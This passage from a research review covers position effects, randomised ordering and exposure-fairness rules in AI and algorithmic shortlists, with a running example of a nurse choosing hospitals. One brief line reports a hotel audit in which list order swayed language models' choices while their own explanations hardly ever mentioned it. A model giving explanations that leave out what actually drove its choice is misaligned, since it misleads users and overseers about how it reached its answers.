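Among candidates who didn't already hold the office, being listed first also raised vote share more for non-white candidates (1.9 points) than for white ones (1.2 points). Freeder and colleagues think this is because voters are otherwise more likely to overlook non-white candidates. Being listed first in some shortlists may likewise help a little-known hospital more than a famous one.

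### Browser choice screens

European regulators have used random order to weaken the advantage of preinstalled web browsers. Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to show Windows users five browsers in random order, but its first version in 2010 did not shuffle them properly, IT World Canada reported. Microsoft's Internet Explorer came last 50 per cent of the time, according to Linux Today's *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, compared with 20 per cent in a fair shuffle. Microsoft confirmed and corrected the error, ITPro's *Microsoft tweaks browser ballot* reports.

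Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU* says each user sees the browsers in random order. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. From the fifteenth month onwards, the screens had raised Firefox use by about 113 per cent on Apple's devices and 12 per cent on Android. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Android showed it mainly on new devices.

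These figures measure the effect of the whole screen, including the requirement to choose, so random order may explain little of the rise. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the authors. By contrast, *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (2026) finds that choice screens typically shift market shares by less than 2 per cent. Both results can be right, because doubling the use of a small browser barely changes the market.

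An earlier experiment measured the effect of order separately. For *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (2023), a report that Mozilla commissioned, Akesson, Luca and colleagues had 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated phone or computer. When moved from first to fourth place, Google's Chrome lost 11 per cent of its users, Firefox lost 16 per cent, and the browser that normally comes with the device, Samsung Internet or Microsoft Edge, lost 38 per cent. The effect was stronger on phones, which listed the browsers vertically, than on computers, which showed them in rows.

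One version of the screen listed the five leading browsers in random order, with seven others in random order below them. Chrome still got 59 per cent of choices and Firefox 20 per cent. By a rough calculation from the published shares, the effective number of browsers was only about 2.5 out of twelve. Random order spreads the benefit of a good position, but people with a favourite still look for it, as would nurses who already know which hospital they want.

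The experiment also tested a screen that listed the four best-known browsers in random order and reserved fifth place for one of eight minor browsers, picked at random. The eight minor browsers together got 1.7 per cent of choices, compared with 5.5 per cent when the screen showed all twelve browsers. When a minor browser did appear on the short list, it was chosen more often, on average 1.7 per cent of the time compared with about 0.7 per cent on the full list. But each screen left out the other seven, and the higher rate did not make up for their absence.

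### Hiring algorithms that try unfamiliar candidates

A standard hiring algorithm learns from people the employer has interviewed before, so it tends to pick similar people again. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built one that gives extra credit to applicants it knows little about:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 30 per cent with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 25 per cent with an uncertainty of 5. Their scores are about 33.9 and 34.8, so the second applicant gets the interview. The result improves later predictions about similar applicants, and their uncertainty bonus shrinks. The algorithm always makes the same choice from the same data, so it isn't a lottery, but like a lottery it tests options that a standard ranking would never try.

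The researchers applied it to past applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. They trained the algorithms on applicants from before 2018 and tested them on nearly 40,000 later applicants, about 13 per cent of whom were Black or Hispanic.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
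| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm's hiring success rate was five percentage points lower than the standard algorithm's, but still far higher than the recruiters'. Without a live trial, the researchers had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done, using results for similar applicants it did interview. The algorithm could also learn only from applicants it selected whom the recruiters had selected too.

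The method could help an assistant learn about the sixth hospital by suggesting it to a few nurses, finding out whether the job suited them, and adjusting the hospital's score. But that requires feedback months later, which a chatbot seldom gets.

### The case for lotteries

Jain and colleagues base their case partly on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed out of fairness. Suppose two patients need a kidney but only one is available, and their chances of survival with it are 51 and 49 per cent. Giving it to the first patient because of that difference leaves the second with no chance, although their claims are almost equal. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives each a chance, which Broome regards as the next best thing to the kidney.

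The argument for randomising is stronger because the scores may be wrong. A system may have too few people like the applicant in its data, or may measure the wrong things. An employer who always follows the scores will then repeat the same mistakes.

The harm grows when many employers use similar systems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the people who applied for ten positions, one vendor's software recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, more than chance would predict. Switching to a different language model may not help much, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors.

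Suppose five hospitals each interview the top ten nurses from the same ranking. The nurse in eleventh place gets no interviews. Now suppose each hospital interviews the top five and draws the other five from the next ten, with roughly equal chances. If the hospitals hold separate draws, the nurse in eleventh place has a 3 per cent chance of getting no interviews.

The lottery spreads out interviews and rejections but creates no extra interviews, so the nurses ranked sixth to tenth lose some of theirs. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms seem to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. The stronger reason for a lottery is therefore fairness to people whom every employer would otherwise reject.

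### Is chance arbitrary?

A nurse who loses a draw may feel that nobody considered her merits, but a strict ranking can be just as arbitrary when candidates' scores are nearly equal. Singh and colleagues describe choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 as essentially random tie-breaking by a rule that is easy to defend.

They also concede that chance is easier to accept when the draw is repeated many times. Two equally good hospitals competing for first place on a thousand lists would each come first about 500 times, but when two equally good nurses compete for one job, only one gets it, even though both had the same chance. The losing nurse also can't check that the draw was fair, whereas outsiders could check Microsoft's faulty shuffle by running it repeatedly.

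A harder problem for weighted lotteries, which the philosopher Brad Hooker raised as an objection to Broome, is that they would sometimes favour someone with a very weak claim over someone with a very strong one. In Jain and colleagues' version, a patient with a 1 per cent chance of survival could win the kidney over a patient with a 99 per cent chance. They accept the objection and propose a partial lottery, like the one in the hospital example, which gives places directly to the strongest candidates, excludes the weakest and draws lots only among those near the cut-off. They also reject lotteries where people are not competing for something scarce, as in criminal trials.

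Some research funders already hold lotteries and describe them as a way to break ties between equally good proposals, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). In surveys it cites, most scientists with doctorates support some use of chance in awarding grants.

### What chance costs

Shuffling good and bad options together lowers quality, as Greminger's hotel simulations showed. Limiting chance to near-ties costs much less.

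Jain and colleagues tested partial randomisation on Swiss records of unemployed people. The aim was to help the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Half the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, and a weighted lottery among those nearest the cut-off filled the rest. The lottery reduced the share of places that went to people who did stay out of work by only 0.8 per cent.

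They did better by using chance only where the predictions were unstable. They trained the same kind of model eleven times on different samples of the data. Everyone selected by all eleven models got a place, and a lottery filled the rest, with each person's chance depending on how many models had selected them. With one type of model, 64.1 per cent of the places went to people who stayed out of work under this lottery, compared with 64.3 per cent without a lottery and 63.7 per cent with a lottery of the same size near the cut-off.

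In a separate simulation, the share of people whom every institution rejected fell by more than 20 per cent with a 2 per cent loss in expected quality, provided there were more than two institutions.

Singh and colleagues found similarly small losses. When they ranked films by scores drawn from each film's plausible range, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 per cent under extreme settings. They also tested the method on 461 users of a paper recommender at a 2020 computer science conference. The method roughly halved the number of papers in the least-seen group. People looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations with or without it. None of the differences in what they read or saved was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

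Randomising can do much more harm when the system has very little information. In a case like one Singh and colleagues describe, an assistant must rank one employer known to be good and twenty unfamiliar ones. One of the twenty is slightly better than the known employer and the rest are useless, but the assistant can't identify the better one. Singh and colleagues' rule never puts the known employer first because it is never the best, so the nurse gets a random unfamiliar name at the top, with a one-in-twenty chance that it is any good.

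They see an advantage in this because it creates a strong reason to learn more about unfamiliar options. But the nurse who needs a job now would be worse off. Their method allows a compromise, in which the system draws scores at random for, say, one list in five and uses its best estimates for the others.

### People who read only the first name

Shuffling can also move the best option out of first place, which hurts someone who takes the top suggestion without reading further. Suppose five hospitals have chances of 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 per cent of suiting the nurse. If she always takes the first name, an accurate ranking gives her a 60 per cent chance of a good match, and a full shuffle gives her 50 per cent. If the top three hospitals instead have chances of 60, 59 and 58 per cent and the assistant shuffles only those, her chance falls by one percentage point on average.

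When one option is clearly best, the assistant should keep it at the top and randomise the options below it. Choices will stay concentrated on the top option because it keeps the full advantage of first place. This benefits nurses who rely on the first name, and others can still find something new by reading the whole list.

Another approach is to show uncertain options separately from the main list. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype for recruiters that adds a second table of candidates whose rank is especially uncertain. Recruiters can turn this table on and set how many candidates it shows. The browser experiment suggests that options placed last will rarely be chosen, but a recruiter who asks to see these candidates may pay them more attention.

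All these limits depend on knowing which options are nearly tied, and a chatbot's confident wording is a poor guide to that. The reordering test that Yin and colleagues suggest for résumés can help. If the model's top choice changes when the options are reordered, they are probably close enough to randomise. If the same option comes out on top every time, it should probably stay first, unless the model is merely biased towards a familiar name.

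## Rules that share out visibility among options

In the lotteries that Singh and colleagues propose, an option's chance of a good place depends on how uncertain its score is. With an exposure-fairness constraint, the designer instead decides what share of attention each option should get, then calculates the placement odds that will produce it.

Suppose two nurses apply for similar posts. The system estimates that 80 per cent of hospitals would find the first nurse suitable and 79 per cent the second, so it always puts the first nurse at the top. Under the usual logarithmic weighting, first place has an exposure of 1 and second place 0.63. The second nurse therefore gets 37 per cent less exposure than the first, although the estimated difference in merit is only about 1 per cent.

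If the system alternates the two nurses, each gets an average exposure of about 0.82. If it divides exposure in proportion to merit, the first nurse should get slightly more than half of the total of 1.631, which comes to 0.821. The share of lists that should have her on top, p, then follows from

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.631 = 0.821

The answer is about 51 per cent. Strict ranking puts her on top every time.

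### From a table of chances to actual lists

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, extended this calculation to any number of options. Their method starts with a table that has a row for each option and a column for each place. Each cell holds the chance that the option appears in that place. Every row and column adds up to 1, because each option takes one place and each place holds one option.

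Two quantities follow from the table:

exposure of an option = sum over places of (chance of that place × weight of that place)

usefulness of the list = sum over options of (merit × exposure)

The designer then adds a fairness constraint, such as requiring that exposure divided by merit be the same for every option. A computer searches for the most useful table that meets the constraint, which it can do quickly because every condition is a simple sum.

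The table below shows a solution for three hospitals whose chances of suiting a nurse are 80, 70 and 60 per cent.

| Hospital | Merit | First place | Second place | Third place | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 0.81 |
| B | 0.7 | 29% | 49% | 22% | 0.71 |
| C | 0.6 | 22% | 0% | 78% | 0.61 |

The system can't fill each place with a separate draw, since hospital A could then be drawn for both first and second place. Instead, it has to split the table into complete orderings of the hospitals. Here it would list them as A, B, C for 49 per cent of nurses, as B, A, C for 29 per cent and as C, A, B for 22 per cent, which reproduces every figure in the table. Such a split always exists, and mathematicians call it a Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition.

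The usefulness of the list falls by about 2 per cent compared with always showing A, B, C. In the example of the two nurses, it falls by only 0.14 per cent.

*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) adapts the method to lists with fewer places than options. For twenty options and five places, for example, the table has twenty rows and five columns, and an option that draws none of the five places is left off that list. This version of the rule covers selecting the options as well as ordering them.

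Singh and Joachims suggest showing the same person the same order whenever they repeat a search, because a list that keeps changing is awkward to use. That would remove one advantage of random ordering for the nurse, who could otherwise find other hospitals by asking again.

### What counts as a fair share

Singh and Joachims don't argue for a single definition of fairness. One of their examples has six applicants for a software job, three men with merits of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranked by merit, the women get about 45 per cent less exposure than the men, although their average merit is only 0.03 lower. (The paper puts the gap at 30 per cent, apparently by comparing each group's share of the total.)

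The simplest rule gives both groups equal average exposure. In a nearly identical version of the example, this reduced usefulness by only 0.4 per cent. But the rule ignores merit, so it would produce the same lists even if the women's merits were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. About half the people on the list would then be unsuitable, and by a rough calculation usefulness would fall by a fifth.

Making exposure proportional to merit avoids that problem, but it isn't always possible. Suppose a list has only two hospitals, with merits of 0.9 and 0.3. The weaker one should get a third as much exposure as the stronger one, but it gets 63 per cent as much even if it always comes second. Adding other hospitals can solve this, because the weaker one can then move further down.

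A group rule can also leave large differences within each group. The first man listed may still get far more exposure than the third, even if their merit is almost the same. Treating each person as a group of one removes that difference, but gives the system many more conditions to meet.

### Evening out attention over many lists

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the proportional rule to individuals and keep a running account. For each option, the system adds up the attention it has received and the attention its merit has earned, both measured as shares of the total. The unfairness so far is

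unfairness = sum over options of |attention received − attention earned|

For each new list, the system chooses the order that reduces this sum the most while keeping the list above a minimum quality. With the two nurses, it would mostly alternate them and occasionally give the first nurse an extra turn at the top. If the designer allows no loss of quality, the system can only swap options with equal scores.

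The researchers tested the method on Airbnb ratings from Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong. When they assumed that the top listing got all the attention, unfairness came close to zero only after every listing had appeared at the top. That took 1,728 lists in Geneva and 4,529 in Hong Kong. In a test on a question-and-answer site, where each person appeared in relatively few lists, attention took longer to balance out.

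This works for a hospital that appears in thousands of lists, but a nurse who applies for three jobs may have found work or given up long before her turn comes. The quality floor can also prevent any reordering. When merit fell steeply down the list and only first place counted, the method could not promote anyone without quality falling below even a 50 per cent floor, so it left the order unchanged.

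### Minimum shares within one list

Another kind of rule works within a single list, by guaranteeing each group a minimum share of the top places however far down a person reads. If a group makes up a share p of the qualified candidates, then for every k

group members in the top k places ≥ p × k, rounded down

If 40 per cent of qualified candidates are women, a proportional ranking rule requires the first woman to appear by third place, the second by fifth, the third by eighth and the fourth by tenth. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) credits Zehlike and colleagues (2017) with an early algorithm of this kind, which added statistical guarantees.

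Rounding makes the rule weak on short lists. On a list of five, it guarantees nothing to a group that makes up less than 20 per cent of the candidates.

LinkedIn put such a rule into its search tool for recruiters, as Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) report in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. The software fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the software adds that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender has not reached its maximum. Each gender's target is its share of all the candidates who match the recruiter's search, so if 30 per cent of them are women, women should make up about 30 per cent of the candidates near the top.

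In a three-week test in 2018, LinkedIn gave the new ranking to half of several hundred thousand recruiters. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 per cent. Before the change, the under-represented gender held roughly 23 per cent fewer of the top 100 places than its target; afterwards, it held about 1 per cent fewer. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiters.

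The test is good evidence that the rule did little harm to recruiters, but much weaker evidence that women benefited, because Geyik and colleagues do not report who received the messages or who got the jobs.

### Do fairer lists change who gets picked?

For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers and showed them lists of ten real workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with errands and odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women. Participants picked four people in order of preference for each of three jobs: moving furniture, staffing an event and shopping.

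Some participants saw the site's own order, some a random order, and some an order from LinkedIn's algorithm, which put the women in second, fourth and sixth place.

| Job | Women's share of first picks: site's order / random / fair rule | Women's share of all four picks: site's order / random / fair rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% / 22.0% / 27.7% | 23.3% / 27.3% / 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% / 22.3% / 28.7% | 29.9% / 30.5% / 32.4% |
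| Shopping | 20.7% / 24.5% / 27.8% | 28.5% / 31.3% / 32.9% |

The fair rule brought women's share of first picks close to 30 per cent, their share of the list. Random order alone produced between half and two thirds of that gain, so much of the benefit came from abandoning the site's order.

The effect also shrank with each additional pick. Over all four picks, the fair rule added only 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points, so it mostly changed which candidates people preferred most. The rule would make more difference to an employer filling one vacancy than to one filling four.

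A higher place on the list gets a candidate more attention, but employers also look at experience. In one of the three sets of workers, the women had completed far fewer jobs than the men, and even under the fair rule they got only 12 per cent of first picks for moving work.

These results probably overstate the rule's effect on an ordinary list. The researchers chose lists with most of the women in the bottom half, where reordering could help most. They also told participants that the algorithm had read full résumés they couldn't see, which gave them a reason to trust its order.

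### Where the assumptions fail

*Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) points out that every exposure rule depends on a model of how people read lists. Suppose two nurses have merits of 0.8 and 0.6. Under the logarithmic weights, the proportional rule lists the first nurse on top 82 per cent of the time, which should give the second 75 per cent as much attention as the first. If hospitals actually give second place 30 per cent as much attention as first place, the second nurse gets 49 per cent as much as the first.

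A platform can reduce this error by measuring its own position effects, for example with random swaps like Thumbtack's. But accurate exposure figures don't guarantee equal results, since Fabris and colleagues found that two groups with equal visibility can have unequal chances of selection.

Errors in the merit scores are harder to correct. Suppose two nurses are equally good but the system underrates one by a fifth, giving them scores of 0.80 and 0.64. Under strict ranking, the underrated nurse gets 37 per cent less exposure than the other. The proportional rule narrows the gap to 20 per cent, which is fair under that rule because it matches the gap in scores. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention instead when rankings may be biased in ways nobody can confidently correct.

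Current hiring software gives some reason for such doubts. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) tested whether search models rank results differently when masculine wording is changed to feminine. With one model in French, the top tens for the two wordings shared only about three entries, and with a smaller model in French and German they shared none. In Dutch, which marks gender less, the order did not change.

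The changes did not always favour men. In French, one model moved entries by an average of 162 places with almost no overall lean towards either gender. A nurse's place on the list would then depend on a word ending that has nothing to do with her work, and comparing group averages would not reveal this.

Exposure rules also have no effect on options that the system never retrieves. If sixty hospitals would suit the nurse but the software finds only twenty of them, a perfect division of exposure still leaves the other forty with none.

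The same limit applies to language models that reorder search results. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) tested six of these models on the top 500 results of Wikipedia searches. It scored each new top ten for relevance and for fairness, meaning how closely the exposure given to groups such as genders and regions matched target shares. With simple keyword searches, the best model more than doubled the relevance score. The fairness score stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 (1 is perfect) for all six models.

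Models that reasoned step by step before ranking spread exposure no more fairly than the others. This shows that judging relevance better won't by itself make exposure fairer, even with 500 results to choose from. Nobody had told the models to consider fairness, so they might do better if instructed to.

A designer would have to connect a chatbot that answers from memory to a catalogue of hospitals before applying an exposure rule to it. Conversation is a further complication because a nurse may ask for more names or change her requirements after the first answer. According to *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers have tested most methods only on fixed lists. They have largely not studied whether the gains last through a conversation.

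### Who benefits

The rules so far protect whoever is on the list. The person choosing benefits only if a rule shows them suitable options they would have missed. Singh and Joachims accept that the balance between the two depends on what the list contains, since job applicants have a stronger claim to exposure than library books do. A hospital's claim is presumably somewhere in between, because it needs applicants but the nurse has to work there.

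The designer must also decide whose exposure to count. Suppose one company owns ten of twenty equally good hospitals, and ten other owners have one each. The company gets half of all exposure if the rule gives each hospital an equal share, but only one eleventh if it gives each owner an equal share. Biega and colleagues call this a policy question. Neither choice makes the list more useful to the nurse.

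Two recent trials in Japan tested whether moving attention towards neglected options helps the market as a whole. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) reports a trial on Wantedly Visit, a site where recruiters browse recommended candidates and message the ones who interest them. For four weeks in late 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw lists that favoured candidates who had received fewer than three recent messages. The system raised a candidate's score only if the match already looked reasonable, and this increase was smaller the more often the candidate appeared near the top of other lists.

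There were 5.4 per cent more matches than among a similar number of recruiters with the usual lists, and the odds that a candidate stopped using the site were about 4 per cent lower. Either difference could be due to chance. Ute and colleagues found no sign that more companies left. The site's aim was to keep its users rather than to meet a fairness standard, but the method is close to an exposure rule and caused no measurable harm.

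The other trial is the best evidence that such a rule can help the people choosing. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, studied Timee, an app for one-off shifts in shops, restaurants and warehouses. Workers save the kinds of job they like and get a message when a new shift comes up. The first person to apply gets it. Timee used to recommend the 16 jobs each worker was most likely to save, so it often sent people to popular jobs with few shifts.

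The researchers simulated several alternatives using Timee's records. Under the old system, 57.6 per cent of workers looking for a shift found one. Capping every job at the same number of recommendations raised this to 64.2 per cent. Dividing recommendations according to need raised it to about 70 per cent.

One version of the need-based rule gives each job 50 points for every place it has recently offered and another 125 for every place left unfilled. A restaurant that offered ten places and filled them all scores 500. A warehouse that offered ten and filled four scores 1,250, so it gets two and a half times as many recommendations.

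This rule concentrated exposure even more than the old system, but on different jobs. In the version Timee adopted, jobs that regularly offered shifts got about 36 recommendations per round, and the rest got about 3. Workers did better under this unequal division than under equal caps because the recommendations led to shifts they could get.

Timee then made the new system the default in one prefecture, Aomori, for a month in early 2026 and compared it with neighbouring Iwate. Matches rose in Aomori, and fewer jobs went almost unseen. Workers were also more likely to save a job they were shown, apparently because they saw fewer repeats. The share of available places that workers filled did not measurably change, though Sekiya and colleagues think a month was too short to show a change. Because the test compared only two prefectures, a local event could explain part of the difference.

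Timee's rule helped because it used information that workers could not see. An assistant could do the same for nurses if hospitals shared their vacancy data, and it would send fewer nurses to the same five employers. But nurses care about more than whether a post is open, and a hospital may have unfilled posts because it is a bad place to work. A rule based on need would recommend that hospital more and more often unless the merit score took nurses' priorities into account.

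A trial of such a rule should therefore count how many nurses took a suitable job at a hospital they would otherwise have missed, and how many were still there a year later. Exposure figures can't measure either outcome, because a hospital can get its full share of attention from nurses who gain nothing by seeing it.

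## Disclosure and user controls

Randomisation and exposure rules change the list directly. A disclosure only gives users information about the list, while a control lets them change it. Disclosures and controls work only if users act on them, for instance by reading further down the list or asking for other options.

### Four things a list could disclose

| Disclosure | What the nurse might see | What she could do with it |
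|---|---|---|
| Payment | "This hospital paid to be listed first" | Read the unpaid entries before judging it |
| Ranking method | "Sorted by travel time, then pay" | Ask for another order, because she cares most about shifts |
| Certainty | "The top three are too close to rank" | Look into all three instead of only the first |
| Omissions | "55 other hospitals meet your requirements" | Ask for more names or add a requirement |

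Only the note about omissions always concerns the selection step, which usually narrows choice more than order does. It is also the hardest note to provide. An assistant connected to a job board could count the hospitals it left out, but a chatbot answering from memory has no list of hospitals to count.

The system's developers have to explain the ranking method, because the model's own explanation is unreliable. In the hotel audit, list position affected the models' choices but hardly ever appeared in their explanations. The developers would also have to measure certainty, for example with Yin and colleagues' reordering test.

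### Warning people about a slanted order

The most detailed evidence on warnings comes from politics. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested whether alerts could reduce an effect that two of them had reported earlier, in which slanted search results move undecided voters towards a candidate. They recruited 3,600 people online just before Britain's 2015 general election. Each person read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, said who they would vote for, and then had up to 15 minutes to research the two men on a mock search engine.

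Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages. For a third of the participants, the pages that most favoured Cameron came first and those that most favoured Miliband came last. Another third saw the reverse, and for the rest the results alternated between the two candidates. Afterwards, everyone said again who they would vote for. The researchers measured

vote shift = (supporters of the favoured candidate after searching − supporters before) / supporters before

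One group of participants saw no alert. A second group saw a banner showing which candidate the order of the results favoured, and a third saw the banner plus a mark beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured.

| Alert | Vote shift | Participants who mentioned the bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Banner and a mark beside each result | 13.8% | 23.4% |

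The 39 per cent shift is relative to the favoured candidate's initial support, so the net change as a share of all participants is smaller. If support rises from 100 people out of 200 to 139, the net change is about one person in five. It is about one in nine with the banner and about one in fourteen with the detailed alert.

The detailed alert probably worked better because it showed people where to look. The slanted lists switched to favoring the other side at the sixteenth result, and people who could see this from the marks spent more time on that result and clicked it more often. Likewise, a mark beside the one hospital with no link to the company running the assistant might help the nurse more than a general notice at the top.

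Noticing the bias without an alert did not protect people from it. Without an alert, the vote shift was 67.9 per cent among people who mentioned the bias and 36.8 per cent among everyone else. Few people mentioned it, and they were self-selected, so noticing may not have caused the larger shift. Some may have taken the bias as a sign that one candidate really was better. With the banner, people who mentioned the bias shifted slightly less than the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

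Only the alternating order prevented the effect completely. So if a designer knows that an order is slanted and can correct it, correcting it should work better than warning people.

### How realistic the voting experiments are

About 86 per cent of the participants lived in the United States and 11 per cent in India, so few if any could vote in the election they were judging. They rated their familiarity with Miliband at 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. They couldn't change the search query, and the researchers had chosen the 15 most slanted pages on each side. A real voter can draw on a party, friends and months of news, and sees search results that aren't sorted from one extreme to the other. Experiments on other debated topics have not always found that order changes opinions.

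These features make the experiment a poor guide to elections, but some of them fit AI shortlists fairly well. A school leaver using one source to choose among unfamiliar universities is in a similar position to an American reading about Miliband, though the student would normally have weeks to decide and more reason to take care.

A bigger difficulty is that the alerts were always right, because independent raters had scored every page and the researchers knew which way each list was biased. Nobody has scored the hospitals on the nurse's list, and an assistant can usually give only a general warning that its answers may be wrong. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and others on searches about vaccination, in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless clear facts came with them, so a standard warning under every chatbot answer will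 probably do no better.

### When an advertising label works as a recommendation

Experiments have found that advertising labels can either attract people or put them off. Filippas and colleagues found that their own label increased the hiring of applicants at the top of the list, and they review two other experiments. Sahni and Nair found that telling users of Zomato, a restaurant search site, that a listing was an advertisement led to more calls to the restaurant. Joo and colleagues found that a similar disclosure on a shopping site reduced both clicks and purchases.

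Both sites could show advertisements anywhere in the results. A label halfway down a page may draw attention to a listing as well as reveal a payment, so these studies don't fully separate what a label means from how visible it is. The extra attention could have helped the restaurants, but it can't explain why the products lost sales.

Economists have a theory, going back to work by Nelson in 1974, of when paying for promotion signals quality. Suppose a hospital can pay $500 for the top place on an assistant's list, which brings 20 extra nurses to visit, and each nurse it recruits is worth $1,000 to it. A good hospital recruits one visitor in ten and earns $2,000. A bad one puts off nearly everyone, recruits one in a hundred and earns $200 on average. Only the good hospital gains by paying, so a label disclosing the payment works as a recommendation.

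The label loses that meaning if nurses can't judge a hospital's quality by visiting. Each hospital then recruits one visitor in ten and finds it worth paying, so nurses can't infer quality from the payment.

An advertisement can even be a sign of poor quality. Suppose a good hospital has no vacancies, while a bad one loses staff so often that each new recruit is worth $10,000 to it. Only the bad hospital has a reason to advertise. Filippas and colleagues point out that employers on a freelancing site might similarly assume that the best workers are too busy to need advertisements. The researchers found the opposite in the market they studied, partly because employers could interview people before hiring them, so it was pointless for weak applicants to pay for advertisements.

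How much people can learn from a label disclosing payment depends on who gains from paying and how much they can check before committing. A nurse considering a job on a ward can visit it and talk to its staff. Someone choosing an insurer or a surgeon can check much less, so they can infer little about quality from the payment.

### Advertising in chatbot answers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of these ads, which will help researchers and journalists see who advertises. But the nurse needs to know about a payment while she is reading her list.

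Labelling is simple when an advertisement has its own box beside or below the answer. It is much harder if a payment affects which hospitals the model names or how favourably it describes them, because there is no separate advertisement to label. The studies of restaurants, shopping and freelancers tested labels on listings that all looked alike. A chatbot's answer is continuous prose, so readers may not be able to tell which sentences a label covers.

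Labeling a paid entry also doesn't restore the option it displaced. If one of five places on a list is for sale, users no longer see the hospital that would have come fifth, even if the new entry is marked "sponsored." Moshary (2024), cited by Filippas and colleagues, found that advertising on a shopping site increased sales of the advertised products but reduced sales of other products by more, so total purchases fell. An assistant could avoid displacing options by adding paid entries to the usual five.

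### Choosing between two algorithms

Another remedy is to let people choose who or what ranks their options. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested whether people can recognise the ranking that serves them better. In his online experiment, 284 Americans chose repeatedly from lists of ten lotteries, each paying $0, $5 or $10 at stated odds. An algorithm had selected the ten from a set of twenty and ordered them.

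Schleef first measured how much risk each person liked, then used the results to build two algorithms. The first put the lotteries that suited the person best at the top. The second balanced the person's tastes against the cost of the prizes, as a site might balance its customers' interests against its own. A cautious person might like a safe lottery that pays $4 on average as much as a risky one that averages $5. The second algorithm would put the safe one higher because it costs less.

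Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" and with no explanation of how either worked. They took the top lottery 44.6 per cent of the time with the algorithm that served their interests and 21.3 per cent of the time with the self-interested one. Even so, the lotteries they chose from the self-interested algorithm's lists paid $0.70 less on average and were worth $0.57 less to them after allowing for each person's attitude to risk.

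They then got $1, which they could keep or spend on raising their chance of getting one of the algorithms for the last ten choices. The chance started at 50 per cent, and each extra percentage point cost 2 cents. On average they spent a net 14 cents on the algorithm that served them, enough to raise their chance of getting it to 57 per cent.

Spending so little was not a mistake. A full dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50 to 100 per cent, so it was worth paying only if that algorithm was worth at least $2 more than the other, and the difference was not that large for anyone. Worryingly, people who stood to gain more did not reliably pay more. Their gains, the time they saved, their attitude to risk and the order in which they encountered the algorithms together explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in what they paid.

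Participants evidently sensed that the lists differed, since they took the top lottery less often, but they couldn't put a value on the difference. Judging the algorithms would have been easier if they had seen the ten lotteries each one left out. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. He also notes that his task was simpler than real shopping, where price, quality and other features vary at once.

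The experiment is less discouraging about choices that come with information. People picking a browser from a choice screen have often heard of several of the options, whereas "Algorithm 2" is a meaningless label. A nurse offered "closest first" or "best reviewed by staff first" could choose by her own priorities without having to learn from experience what each order does. Schleef suggests testing whether information about the algorithms would improve people's choices, but his experiment didn't test this.

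### Controls that change the request

Three other controls would let the nurse state her priorities before seeing any names, ask for more options, or look at the options the assistant rejected. No published study seems to have tested any of these with people using AI shortlists, so the case for them rests on related evidence.

| Control | Nearest evidence | Tested with people using AI shortlists? |
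|---|---|---|
| Stating priorities first | Detailed requests changed which brands language models named | No known test |
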